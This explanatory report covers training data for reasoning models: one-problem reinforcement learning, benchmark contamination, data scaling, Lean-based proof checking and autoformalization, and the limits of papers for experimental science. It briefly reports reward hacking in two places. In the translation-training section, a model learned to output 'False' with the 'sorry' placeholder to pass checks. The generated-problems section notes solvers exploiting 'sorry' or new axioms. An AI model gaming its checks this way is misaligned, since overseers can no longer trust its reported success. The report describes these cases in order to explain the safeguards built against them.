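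Changing the stored answer from 12.8 to the accurate 12.7 made little difference to the model's performance. With 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes guessed, its best MATH500 score was only 57.0. An absurdly large number that the model never guessed lowered the score less, to 64.4, because no attempt ever earned a reward. On the full set, making 60% of the answers wrong lowered the average by only 1.3 points.

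Training on one problem still involved many attempts. Each step used 128 copies of the problem with 8 attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. By then it had made about 1.6 million attempts, as many as in the example with 10,000 problems.

Training could continue because some groups still contained a mistake. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of groups of 8 solutions do, so a step with 128 groups has about ten useful ones. The bonus for varied output kept the model making a few mistakes. Later, its solutions to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish surrounding the correct calculation, while its answers to test questions stayed readable.

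Many other single problems also worked, including some that the researchers' selection method had ranked near the bottom. The two clear failures were a problem with a wrong stored answer and one that was too hard, and the model almost never earned a reward on either. Average scores on the six tests also varied between models.

| Model | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain from one problem |
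|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 59% |

Training on one problem came closest to matching training on the full set for the two models with specialised mathematical pretraining. The distilled DeepSeek model, which already produced long reasoning traces, began to get worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on 4 or 16 problems.

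In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using sets of 8, 16, 128, 256 and 1,209 problems. Accuracy was nearly the same with 16 or more problems, but lower with 8. Wang and colleagues had earlier succeeded with a single problem, but they ranked their problems by first training the model on the full set, so their result may understate how many problems a developer needs at the start.

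Zhang and colleagues also argue theoretically that, under their assumptions, the number of updates needed grows only in proportion to ln(ε/ε′), where ε is the gap between the model's initial performance and the best it could reach, and ε′ is the gap a developer will accept. Cutting a 40-point gap to 2.5 points therefore takes only a third more updates than cutting it to 5 points (ln 16 versus ln 8).

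This result is about updates rather than distinct problems. It assumes that each update draws on the full range of problems, which 16 repeated problems don't represent, and that pretraining has left the model at a point where small steps reliably lead towards the best solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the theorem, but it covers only one small model.

### Existing ability and familiar test questions

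Wang and colleagues largely agree with the objection that one-example training draws out an ability the model already had, since a single algebra problem contains almost no new knowledge. They also cite earlier work in which models trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than their base models when both had many attempts at each problem.

That pattern may not hold for every run, since the K2 Team's model learned to solve some office tasks that it had always failed. A run with one problem is also a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can teach something new, because there is so little to learn from one problem.

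Contamination is also hard to rule out, because the MATH questions had been public for years when Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math, and Alibaba did not release its training corpus. If a model has already seen a test question with its answer, a little training that fixes its output format could produce a large gain without improving its reasoning.

The AIME scores are some evidence of whether this happened. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, after that year's AIME and before the next one. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 8.7 points on the 2024 test but only 2.5 on the 2025 test, and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 11.7 and 4.1. Contamination would produce this pattern, but the 2025 problems could also have suited the models less well, and with 30 problems in each test the evidence is weak. Still, the 2025 gains are probably a safer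 guide than the jump of almost 37 points on MATH500.

Developers can remove test questions from a fine-tuning set, but the usual methods are imperfect. Muennighoff and colleagues searched for shared runs of eight words or word pieces, a method that can miss reworded questions, as MegaMath's filter can. Moshkov and colleagues used a language model to find questions that closely resembled those in a benchmark, and removed about 10,000 of their 550,000 problems. Filtering the fine-tuning set also cannot remove what the starting model learned in pretraining.

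New questions are a stronger safeguard. Guha and colleagues set aside several tests, including the 2025 AIME, until they had chosen their recipe. Moshkov and colleagues checked their progress on 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025, then entered a contest with 50 problems that had never appeared online. Their model solved 34 and won. This result is good evidence that fine-tuning on a large set can improve performance on unfamiliar problems, although it doesn't show how many of the 540,000 problems the model needed.

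### What more problems add

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of additional data more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, arranged from easy to hard, and repeated each setup three times. They tested the models on 500 other problems from the same collection. If L is the share of test problems a model gets wrong, N its number of parameters and D the amount of training data, their law is

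log L = −k(N) × log D + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model of a given size, and k(N) sets how fast errors fall as data increases:

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

K is the limit that k approaches in very large models, and N₀ is the model size at which k is half of K. For base models, fitting the data law to models of up to 32 billion parameters gave K = 0.163 and N₀ = 17 billion, and the fitted law predicted the 72-billion-parameter model well. The table uses these constants.

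| Parameters | k | Reduction in errors with twice the data | With ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3.2% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7.1% | 22% |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 8.7% | 26% |

Larger models learn more from the same problems, but more data brings modest gains at every size. Halving the largest model's error rate would take about 190 times as much data, if the scaling law held that far. It may not, because easy problems stop producing useful groups as a model improves.

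The same formula fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but with different constants. Doubling the data would cut errors by about 5% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 7% for the comparable instruction-tuned Qwen model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the scaling depends on the training process, not the particular model. The shared formula supports this conclusion, but the different constants suggest that earlier training still affects how much a model gains from each problem.

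One experiment held the total amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. In a run with room for 50,000 problem uses, a developer could therefore use 2,000 problems 25 times each, but 500 problems used 100 times each would be too few. Ten passes over 10,000 problems would be well within the safe range.

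Two features of Wang and colleagues' experiment may explain why they could use the sail problem thousands of times despite this limit. Their model began with a formatting fault that almost any problem could help to fix, and the bonus for varied output may have delayed overfitting. Tan and colleagues' result is a better guide for an ordinary training run because they used a larger set of problems and range of models.

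The benefits were mostly in mathematics. Scores improved on separate mathematics tests, from school word problems to the AIME, but barely changed on programming and science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

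## Making new training data with proof checkers and generated problems

Proofs have no final number to compare with a known answer, but a program can check them if someone writes them in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier theorems, so a developer can collect millions of correct proofs without reading them.

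### From a statement to a training example

The process starts with a statement in ordinary language, taken from a textbook or a competition or invented by a model. A model translates it into Lean, a task called autoformalization. For the odd-number theorem, the result could be

```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

Here ℕ stands for the natural numbers and "Finset.range n" for the numbers from 0 to n − 1, so the terms of the sum are 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 2n − 1.

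A second model, the prover, then searches for a proof. It proposes a tactic, which is a short command (for example, to use induction on n), and Lean returns the goals that remain. Induction leaves two goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1, and both need only a little algebra. When no goals remain, a small program at the core of Lean checks the complete proof. If the proof passes, the developer trains the prover on it and repeats the process with the improved prover.

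Failed attempts can also be useful, because Lean identifies the first step that went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) scored the valid steps before the first error separately from everything after it. With 64 attempts per problem, this raised one prover's success rate on miniF2F from 56.7% to 59.2%, but left it at about 19% on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems.

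The weak point is the translation. Suppose the translator counts from 1 and writes the terms as 2i − 1:

```
∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i - 1) = n ^ 2
```

The range still starts at 0, and in Lean a subtraction of natural numbers gives 0 when the true result would be negative. The terms are therefore 0, 1, 3 and so on. For n = 2 they add up to 1 instead of 4, so the statement compiles but is false. A different slip produces a statement that is true but nearly empty:

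```
∃ n : ℕ, ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2
```

This statement only requires the formula to hold for at least one n, so the case n = 0 is enough to prove it. Lean would correctly accept the proof, because it checks the proof against the formal statement and has no access to the original sentence.

Similar errors occur in practice. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) show a typical output of a translation model they trained. The original problem is to show that a holomorphic (complex-differentiable) function is constant if its imaginary part is constant. One assumption in the translation is that every set of complex numbers is open. This is false, so the theorem is true only because it applies to no function. Another assumption should require the imaginary part to be constant, but requires only that equal values of the function have equal imaginary parts, which is true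 of any function.

### How much formal mathematics exists

Most human-written Lean mathematics is in Mathlib, a library that volunteers have built since 2017. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* gives its size as 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them automatically generated. An older copy of the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems. Other counts use different units. Kurgan and colleagues find 351,397 declarations in recent versions, about 90% of the total in the 25 Lean libraries they examined, and *Compression is all you need* (2026) counts roughly 500,000 elements.

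None of these sources gives a total in tokens, but the number of lines allows a rough estimate. Mathlib reached 2 million lines in October 2025, as van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million*, and over 300,000 of them were blank, according to a reply in the same discussion. At 10 to 20 tokens per non-blank line, the library would have about 17 to 34 million tokens.

A middle estimate of 25 million tokens is about as much text as 1,500 arXiv papers. The estimate for the whole mathematical literature is about 3,000 times larger, and MegaMath's ordinary web pages are about 10,000 times larger. Mathlib has about one theorem for every 40 theorem-like statements that Kurgan and colleagues extracted from arXiv.

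AI is now adding to this stock quickly. *Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive with 3.2 million lines of Lean, more than Mathlib had in late 2025. *FormaTheoria* (2026) reports more than 994,000 lines built from the literature as groundwork for formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Even with no overlap, these two collections and Mathlib would total only about 60 to 120 million tokens.

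The newer code is also less suited to reuse. *Lean Census* (2026), which studies AI-generated Lean code, classifies 29% of Mathlib's theorems as single-use, compared with 34% to 53% in six other libraries. Proofs longer than 200 tokens make up 26% of the proof text in Mathlib and up to 74% elsewhere. A model trained mainly on such code might learn to write long, single-purpose proofs instead of general lemmas that other proofs can use.

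### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented case of a system that learned mostly from its own proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. If each statement takes 100 tokens, the statements alone would total 8 billion tokens, about 300 times the size of Mathlib.

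To train the translator, Lean experts first formalized about 2,500 problems by hand, and the team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on them. The model then translated problems that already had an expert version, and the team kept a translation only if AlphaProof could prove it equivalent to that version. Repeating this produced about 70,000 training examples. The equivalence test is a Lean proof, so it reliably catches changes of meaning, but it works only when a correct formal version already exists.

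Lean experts judged the finished translator's output correct for 60% of 50 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. It was correct only a third of the time on Olympiad combinatorics. The team also translated each problem many times, which made it more likely that at least one version was correct.

Wrong translations did less harm than these rates suggest, because AlphaProof could still practise on a statement that differed from its source. For each attempt, it chose at random whether to look for a proof or a disproof, so a false statement such as the 2i − 1 version of the odd-number theorem would have given it a disproof to learn from.

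AlphaProof's prover is a network with 3 billion parameters. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, for roughly 50 passes, with parts of the text hidden to limit overfitting. It then trained on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing a stage of a proof with the tactic a person had used there. The tactics totaled only about 5 million tokens. In the main stage, 90% of the training examples came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs and 10% from Mathlib.

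The prover's scores on unseen problems rose throughout the main stage. The table gives the final system's success rates with different amounts of computing time per problem on Google's TPU chips.

| Computing time per problem | miniF2F | Past IMO problems, except geometry | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
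| 50 TPU-days of extra training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of extra training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after experts had translated them by hand. AlphaGeometry 2, a specialised system, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was at silver-medal level.

Making the problems took more compute than training on them. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, the main training stage about 80,000, and fine-tuning on Mathlib about 10. The method still depended on a million problems written by humans. The final scores don't show how many of those problems, or of the 80 million translations, the system needed.

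### Provers in 2026

By 2026, specialised provers like AlphaProof faced strong competition from general models that use Lean as a tool. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, reports that Anthropic's Claude formalized the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with occasional human direction. GPT-6 Astra formalized and checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution in 17 hours. Numina-Lean-Agent (2026) gives a general coding agent access to Lean and a search tool, with no proof-specific training.

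OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how many formal statements or proofs their models trained on. Developers of smaller provers often disclose more, but Jiang and colleagues decline to put corpus sizes in one table because some developers count statements while others count proofs, steps or repositories. AlphaProof's 80 million statements are therefore a useful reference point but not necessarily the largest set.

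OpenAI did disclose how much text its work on Navier–Stokes produced. According to Jiang and colleagues, about 10,000 agents generated about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, more than the 80 billion estimated for all published mathematics papers. Most of that text must be failed attempts and messages between agents, which papers leave out. OpenAI can keep and filter it, whether or not it has trained on any of it.

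### Translating whole textbooks

Wrong translations were tolerable in AlphaProof's training, but a library for people to use needs correct ones. In *M2F*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) translated 479 pages of two textbooks and some research-paper material into 153,853 lines of Lean in about three weeks. They used a general model through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, rather than training a prover.

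The system first wrote every definition and theorem in Lean, using the placeholder "sorry" for each missing proof. Lean accepts a file with such placeholders but marks the proofs as incomplete. Once the statements compiled, the system froze them and replaced the placeholders with proofs. At both stages it kept an edit only if Lean's output showed progress, such as fewer errors or fewer missing proofs.

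All the statements compiled, and the system completed all 875 proofs. The token totals cover both stages.

| Source | Pages | Lines of Lean | Proofs completed | Tokens used | Tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real analysis textbook | 312 | 34,327 | 339 | 160 million | 0.5 million |
| Convex analysis textbook | 140 | 105,682 | 499 | 336 million | 2.4 million |
| Research-paper material | 27 | 13,844 | 37 | 19 million | 0.7 million |
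| Total | 479 | 153,853 | 875 | 516 million | 1.1 million |

Formalizing real analysis probably took few resources because Mathlib already covers much of it, including the mean value theorem. Repeated feedback was essential because, in tests on one part of each source, a single attempt per proof completed only 45% to 64% of the proofs.

Translating the 690,000 mathematics papers on arXiv would take about 15 trillion tokens, assuming 20 pages per paper and the average of 1.1 million tokens per page. The largest K2-Horizon model processed about as many tokens in pretraining. Translating the whole literature would take about 106 trillion. Both estimates are very rough, since 27 pages are a poor sample of research and many papers rely on theorems that nobody has formalized.

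Formalizing theorems in a new area can require a lot of groundwork. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes formalizing one theorem behind a major result in quantum computing theory. The formalization took 126,367 lines and 110 days.

The perfect success rate for proofs does not show that the statements matched their sources. To check this, M2F used a human expert, who compared each theorem with its source and found nothing to correct. It did not use a model for the final check because a model might overlook the mistakes that the translating model makes. This reasoning is sound, but M2F kept no separate record of the audit in early runs, so outsiders would have to repeat much of the work to confirm its result.

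An error in FATE-H, a benchmark of advanced algebra problems, supports their caution. The system solved 96 of the 100 problems, compared with 80 for the specialised Seed-Prover 1.5. One of the four it failed turned out to be impossible because the benchmark's Lean statement was inconsistent. GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had checked the statement without noticing the inconsistency.

### Learning to translate without paired examples

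Pairs of ordinary and formal statements are scarce, but Huang and colleagues trained a language model to translate between the two using only 859 statements in ordinary language. Each formal translation received a reward of 1 if it compiled and DeepSeek-V3, another language model, judged that it matched the original, and 0 otherwise.

The test set contained 1,000 theorems and exercises from undergraduate textbooks. With one attempt at each, the method raised the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's translations that passed both checks from 2.4% to 9.6%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on 25,200 translated pairs raised it to 7.5%. With 16 attempts, the new method reached 33.6% and supervised fine-tuning reached 21.2%.

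Both checks were necessary. Without the meaning check, the model learned to answer with the theorem "False", with "sorry" in place of a proof. These answers all compiled, but none matched the original problem. Without the compiler check, the model copied the original problem into its answer. The judge approved about 75% of the answers, but almost none were valid Lean.

The judge's errors also affect the reported scores. In a sample of compiled translations that people also reviewed, the evaluation model accepted 50.4% and the people accepted 38.8%. The gap was about as large for an older translator trained differently, so there is no sign that the new one had learned to exploit its judge. The new translator's true success rate is still probably lower than 9.6%.

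### Problems that models invent

A developer can also have a model write the problems. In self-play, a proposer writes statements and a solver tries to prove them, and one network may do both jobs. STP, a 7-billion-parameter prover from 2025, used repeated self-play and solved 67.6% of miniF2F, according to the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Goedel-Prover, which is the same size and trained on translated problems, solved 64.7% with the same number of attempts. The gap is only seven problems, and the two systems differ in other ways.

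The proposer has to adjust its problems as the solver improves, usually by favouring statements that the solver proves only some of the time. AlphaProof similarly prioritised translated problems that were new or had mixed results, less often tried those it had mastered, and dropped any it had disproved. After a failed attempt, it also allowed more search on the next one to avoid dropping the problem too early.

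Generated problems contributed most to AlphaProof when it was stuck. The extra training in its results table used variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. For the odd-number theorem, a variant might be to find the sum of the first n even numbers, or to prove only the step from n to n + 1. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of variants for each target, starting from 791 example pairs of problems and variants and using promising variants as the basis for more.

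AlphaProof practised on these generated problems until it solved the target problem or ran out of time. With 500 TPU-days per problem, it scored about 15 points higher on past IMO problems and 17 points higher on the Putnam than it did with a 12-hour search. Some of the gain must come from using much more computing. A person chose each target, so the result isn't evidence that a model can decide for itself which mathematics is worth exploring.

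Self-play can easily produce large numbers of trivial statements. A proposer could write that the first 1,000 odd numbers add up to 1,000², then do the same for 1,001, and so on. Each statement is new and true, but a solver that can already prove the general theorem learns nothing from it. Theorems with contradictory assumptions are also trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction. Rewarding difficulty doesn't fully solve this, because a proposer can make a problem hard by using enormous numbers, like those in the factoring problems in the K2 Team's collection.

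Low variety is harder to notice, because every item may be correct. AlphaProof's 80 million statements came from 1 million problems, or about 80 versions of each, so they cover far less mathematics than 80 million separate problems would. Removing exact duplicates helps only a little when the same idea recurs with different numbers or variable names. Developers also need new topics, which so far have mostly come from people.

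A solver can also exploit gaps in the check. A program that tests only whether a file compiles would accept "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or a new axiom that assumes the result. Google DeepMind therefore ran a separate final check on every AlphaProof proof to confirm that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. In June 2026 the Lean project launched Comparator, which rechecks proofs independently in a protected environment. These tools close the gaps in checking proofs, but they don't detect errors in the statement being proved. Hubert and colleagues had to correct the miniF2F benchmark because some of its statements were false or had contradictory assumptions.

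### Lean or a model as the judge

Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and a model can judge a proof in that form without translating it into a formal language. But models sometimes accept wrong proofs, and reinforcement learning magnifies these mistakes.

Huang and colleagues measured how often models made this kind of mistake when judging translations. They took correct formal statements and had a language model alter them. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 93.5% of the altered statements and accepted 76.8% of the correct ones. The share of accepted translations that are wrong also depends on how many were right to begin with. At these rates, if only 10% of translations are right, about 43% of those the model accepts will be wrong.

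Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge rejects a wrong translation with probability s, and its errors are independent, it rejects n wrong translations in a row with probability sⁿ. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, s was 79.7%, so the chance of it rejecting eight wrong translations in a row is only about 16%. A developer who keeps trying until the judge approves is therefore partly selecting for the judge's mistakes.

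The same calculation applies to training on proofs. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model and all 16 attempts in a group are wrong. If the judge is as good as DeepSeek-V3 was on translations, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong proof is 1 − 0.935¹⁶, or about 66%. If it accepts exactly one, that proof receives an advantage of about +3.9, far more than a correct proof of an easier problem would get. With Lean as the judge, all 16 attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing from the group, which is much better than being rewarded for a wrong proof.

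Lean proofs are also quick to check once they are in the right form. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest independent program checked all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. Several others got the same result, so nobody has to trust a single checker.

Human referees are still the standard for checking research proofs written in ordinary language, but they are far too slow for training. In October 2026, the First Proof test needed 30 experts to assess five AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. By the referees' scores, GPT-6 Astra passed on seven problems for $36, and a system called ProofCouncil passed on nine for $1,888. A proof could pass with minor errors that Lean would reject. The referees also scored how well each proof was written and whether it credited earlier work.

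Formalizing a proof after finding it may become the practical compromise. Writing the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took about a fifth as long as finding the solution, and a person only has to check that the final statement and its definitions match the original problem. Formalization would take much longer in subjects where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. AlphaProof could not state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean because Mathlib had no suitable treatment of congruence or of circles inscribed in a triangle.

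## Whether papers are enough for the experimental sciences

A proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so a referee or a program like Lean can check it from the text. A paper in an experimental science only summarises its evidence. If a cancer paper reports that a drug shrank tumours in mice by 40%, the evidence is the measurement of each tumour, but most readers see only an average and a graph. With the measurements, they could check the calculation, but someone would still have to treat more mice to find out whether the effect is real.

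A model trained on such papers learns mainly what researchers concluded. Papers improved models' specialist knowledge in the *Data Darwinism* experiments, but a scientist who wants to judge a result or plan the next experiment also needs the measurements, the full procedure and the failed attempts, which papers often leave out.

### Missing measurements and procedures

Most medical papers come without their data. Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing*, combined 105 studies that examined about 2.1 million articles. They estimate that 8% of articles published between 2016 and 2021 included a statement that their data were public, but only 2% had data anyone could immediately obtain. For computer code, both figures were below 0.5%. Private requests to authors for data succeeded between 0% and 37% of the time, depending on the study.

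Researchers who promise to share their data often don't. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) looked at 487 clinical trials in three leading medical journals. Researchers on 334 of the trials declared that they would share data, but only two trials had anonymised patient records on a journal's website. Privacy is a good reason to restrict such records, but it can't explain missing data on cells or mice.

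Data-sharing rates vary a lot between samples. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* found shared data for about 70% of 204 biomedical papers, far above the estimate by Hamilton and colleagues. Some fields, such as genetics, have public archives that researchers routinely use, so the mix of fields in each sample probably explains part of the difference.

A paper's description of its analysis is often too vague to follow without the data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers and obtained the authors' data for 144. They reproduced the published results exactly for about three quarters of the papers they tested with both data and code, but for only about a tenth of those where they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources.

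Laboratory procedures are even harder to recover from the text. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. No paper described an experiment fully enough for the team to write a protocol without asking the original authors. Even the better descriptions left out details such as catalogue numbers and how densely the cells were growing. The worst omitted how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse and which days they took measurements.

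The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for only four experiments. After Errington and colleagues wrote to the authors, they still lacked these data for 68% of the experiments. Authors were very helpful for 41% of experiments, but for 32% they were no help or didn't reply. The team eventually completed 50 experiments.

One experiment tested a cancer drug together with a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, that helps it enter tumours. The paper gave the strain and sex of the mice and the number of cells implanted, but no detailed method for growing the tumours, so the laboratory repeating the experiment used its own standard method. It also had to guess how the original laboratory had measured the stained area in its tissue samples. A language model asked to expand the paper could make equally sensible guesses, but it would have no way to find out what the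 original laboratory did.

### Missing negative results

Journals prefer experiments that work. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examined a sample of 200 papers, in which 2,747 of 3,066 claims, or about 90%, had statistically significant results. Real research can't succeed that often unless researchers mostly test things they already know.

Suppose that laboratories test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are right. If their experiments detect 80% of real effects and give false positives for 5% of wrong ideas, they will get 80 true positives and 45 false ones. If journals publish only those 125 results, 36% of the literature is wrong, even though everyone followed the rules. A model trained on it would get none of the 875 negative results, and so no direct evidence that nine in ten ideas fail or of which ones already have.

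Selection also exaggerates real effects, because an experiment that happens to overestimate an effect is more likely to reach significance. The same project retested 274 claims from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test of significance. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation in an outcome, while one of 0.10 explains 1%.

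A failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, since the two studies may differ in some way that nobody thought important. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found a correlation of 0.43 between the effect sizes in the original studies and in the replications. A model trained on published results would therefore learn something about which effects are large, but it would be overconfident about most of them.

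Laboratory biology may be no better. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used three common methods, two in cells or molecules and one in animals. Between 15% and 45% of the results held up, depending on the criterion, and the original effects were typically 60% larger than those in the repeats. Ovenden (2026), in *What a 7-Year Replication Project Says About Your Lab*, gives a range of 20% to 44% for the same project and says that it took seven years and cost about $240,000.

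The cost averaged about $2,500 for each of the 96 replications that an independent committee accepted as valid, and these were fairly simple experiments. By comparison, the fastest independent Lean checker checked every proof in Mathlib in about a minute. This difference affects any attempt to train a model on checked scientific answers.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold

Protein science shows what researchers can achieve when they share their measurements. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence.

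AlphaFold learned from experimentally measured protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that opened in 1971. In 2020, DeepMind put the number of structures at about 170,000. For each training example, the system received a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins from other species, predicted where the atoms should be and compared its prediction with the measured positions. The related sequences contain clues to the protein's shape. If a change at position 10 in the chain usually comes with a matching change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein.

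DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on synthetic data. It used an already trained version to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, then trained on that version's most confident predictions. This worked because that version had first learned from real structures.

To determine one of those structures, researchers usually have to purify a protein, then either grow crystals of it and fire X-rays at them or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. The archive's American operators estimate that determining a structure again would cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, 170,000 structures would cost $17 billion.

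The papers that announced the structures could not have replaced the archive. A protein of 300 amino acids has about 2,400 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and each needs three coordinates, so its structure file contains about 7,200 coordinates. The paper might give a picture, a measure of the experiment's precision and the distances between a few important atoms. A reader could learn how the protein works, but could not reconstruct the positions of the other atoms.

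The archive isn't especially large as text. At three tokens per coordinate, the 300-amino-acid protein takes about 21,600 tokens, a little more than an average arXiv paper. If all 170,000 structures were that size, their coordinates would come to about 3.7 billion tokens, less than a twentieth of the estimate for the mathematical literature. On these rough figures, each token cost more than $4 to produce.

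Sequences are much cheaper to collect, and there are many more of them. The Context's *Biohub's Protein World Model* (2026) describes ESMC, a protein language model trained on about 2.8 billion sequences. Its developers hypothesize that because evolution keeps proteins that work, a model that learns to predict which amino acids evolution has kept will also learn the rules of folding. The sequences contain almost no prose, and at 300 amino acids each, they would come to about 840 billion tokens, ten times the estimate for published mathematics.

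### Why cancer biology has no equivalent

The Protein Data Bank is useful for training partly because every entry records the same thing, the positions of atoms, and partly because journals made depositing those coordinates a condition of publication. Preclinical cancer biology, the research on cells and animals that comes before trials in people, has neither advantage. One experiment may measure tumour volume after 30 days, and another how far cells spread across a dish.

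| | Structural biology | Preclinical cancer biology |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | About 170,000 structures in standard formats by 2020 | Needed data public for 4 of the 193 experiments chosen by Errington and colleagues |
| What text supplies | Chemical principles, the protein's function, reasons to study it | Hypotheses, known pathways, general methods, reported effects |
| What only measurement supplies | Positions of the atoms, whether a new design binds | Size of the effect, variation between animals, whether it recurs |

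A model could therefore learn from papers why a gene might matter in prostate cancer and suggest a reasonable drug to test, but it would have a poor basis for predicting how much a tumour would shrink. Better sharing would help, but even a complete archive of past cancer experiments would be harder to learn from than 170,000 sets of coordinates.

Data sharing is improving slowly. *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available* examined 306 cancer articles from 2019. Of these, 59 stated that some data were available, and most of those statements did lead to data. Only one article followed the main archiving guidelines. These guidelines matter for training because a developer can't easily combine thousands of spreadsheets with unexplained column names.

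### Designing proteins with a general model

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a result that seems to support the view that text is enough. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence that the designs bound to all five targets.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of each target and designed the shape of a small protein to attach to it. For one target, it proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would fit that way. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences for the shapes and chose which candidates to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the designed proteins, and 35 (10.9%) bound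 to their targets.

oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from a Japanese news site, lists 18 successes for a target called IL-17A and only one for TrkA. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a 19% success rate in its original 2023 paper, with 95 designs for each of five targets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, since both depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as binding.

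GPT-6.2 did better when it started from something that already worked. In a second experiment, it rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. The result shows a useful skill, but it is weaker evidence of design from first principles because the original fragments already had the right overall shape.

In computer tests, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements of MotifBench, a protein-design benchmark, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's. oaoage notes that memorised answers may have affected some of the benchmarks. In its 2025 description of GPT-4b micro, a specialised model trained on protein data, OpenAI had warned that computer tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not carry over to real proteins.

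The laboratory results show that a general model can turn scientific knowledge into working proteins, at least with help, but not that the knowledge came from papers. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what GPT-6 trained on, and structure files and sequence databases are public text that a web crawler could collect. The structures of the targets came from experiments, as did much of the training data for the specialised models that picked the sequences and candidates. A cleaner test would train two models on the same papers, give only one of them protein data files as well, and compare their designs in the laboratory using the same filters.

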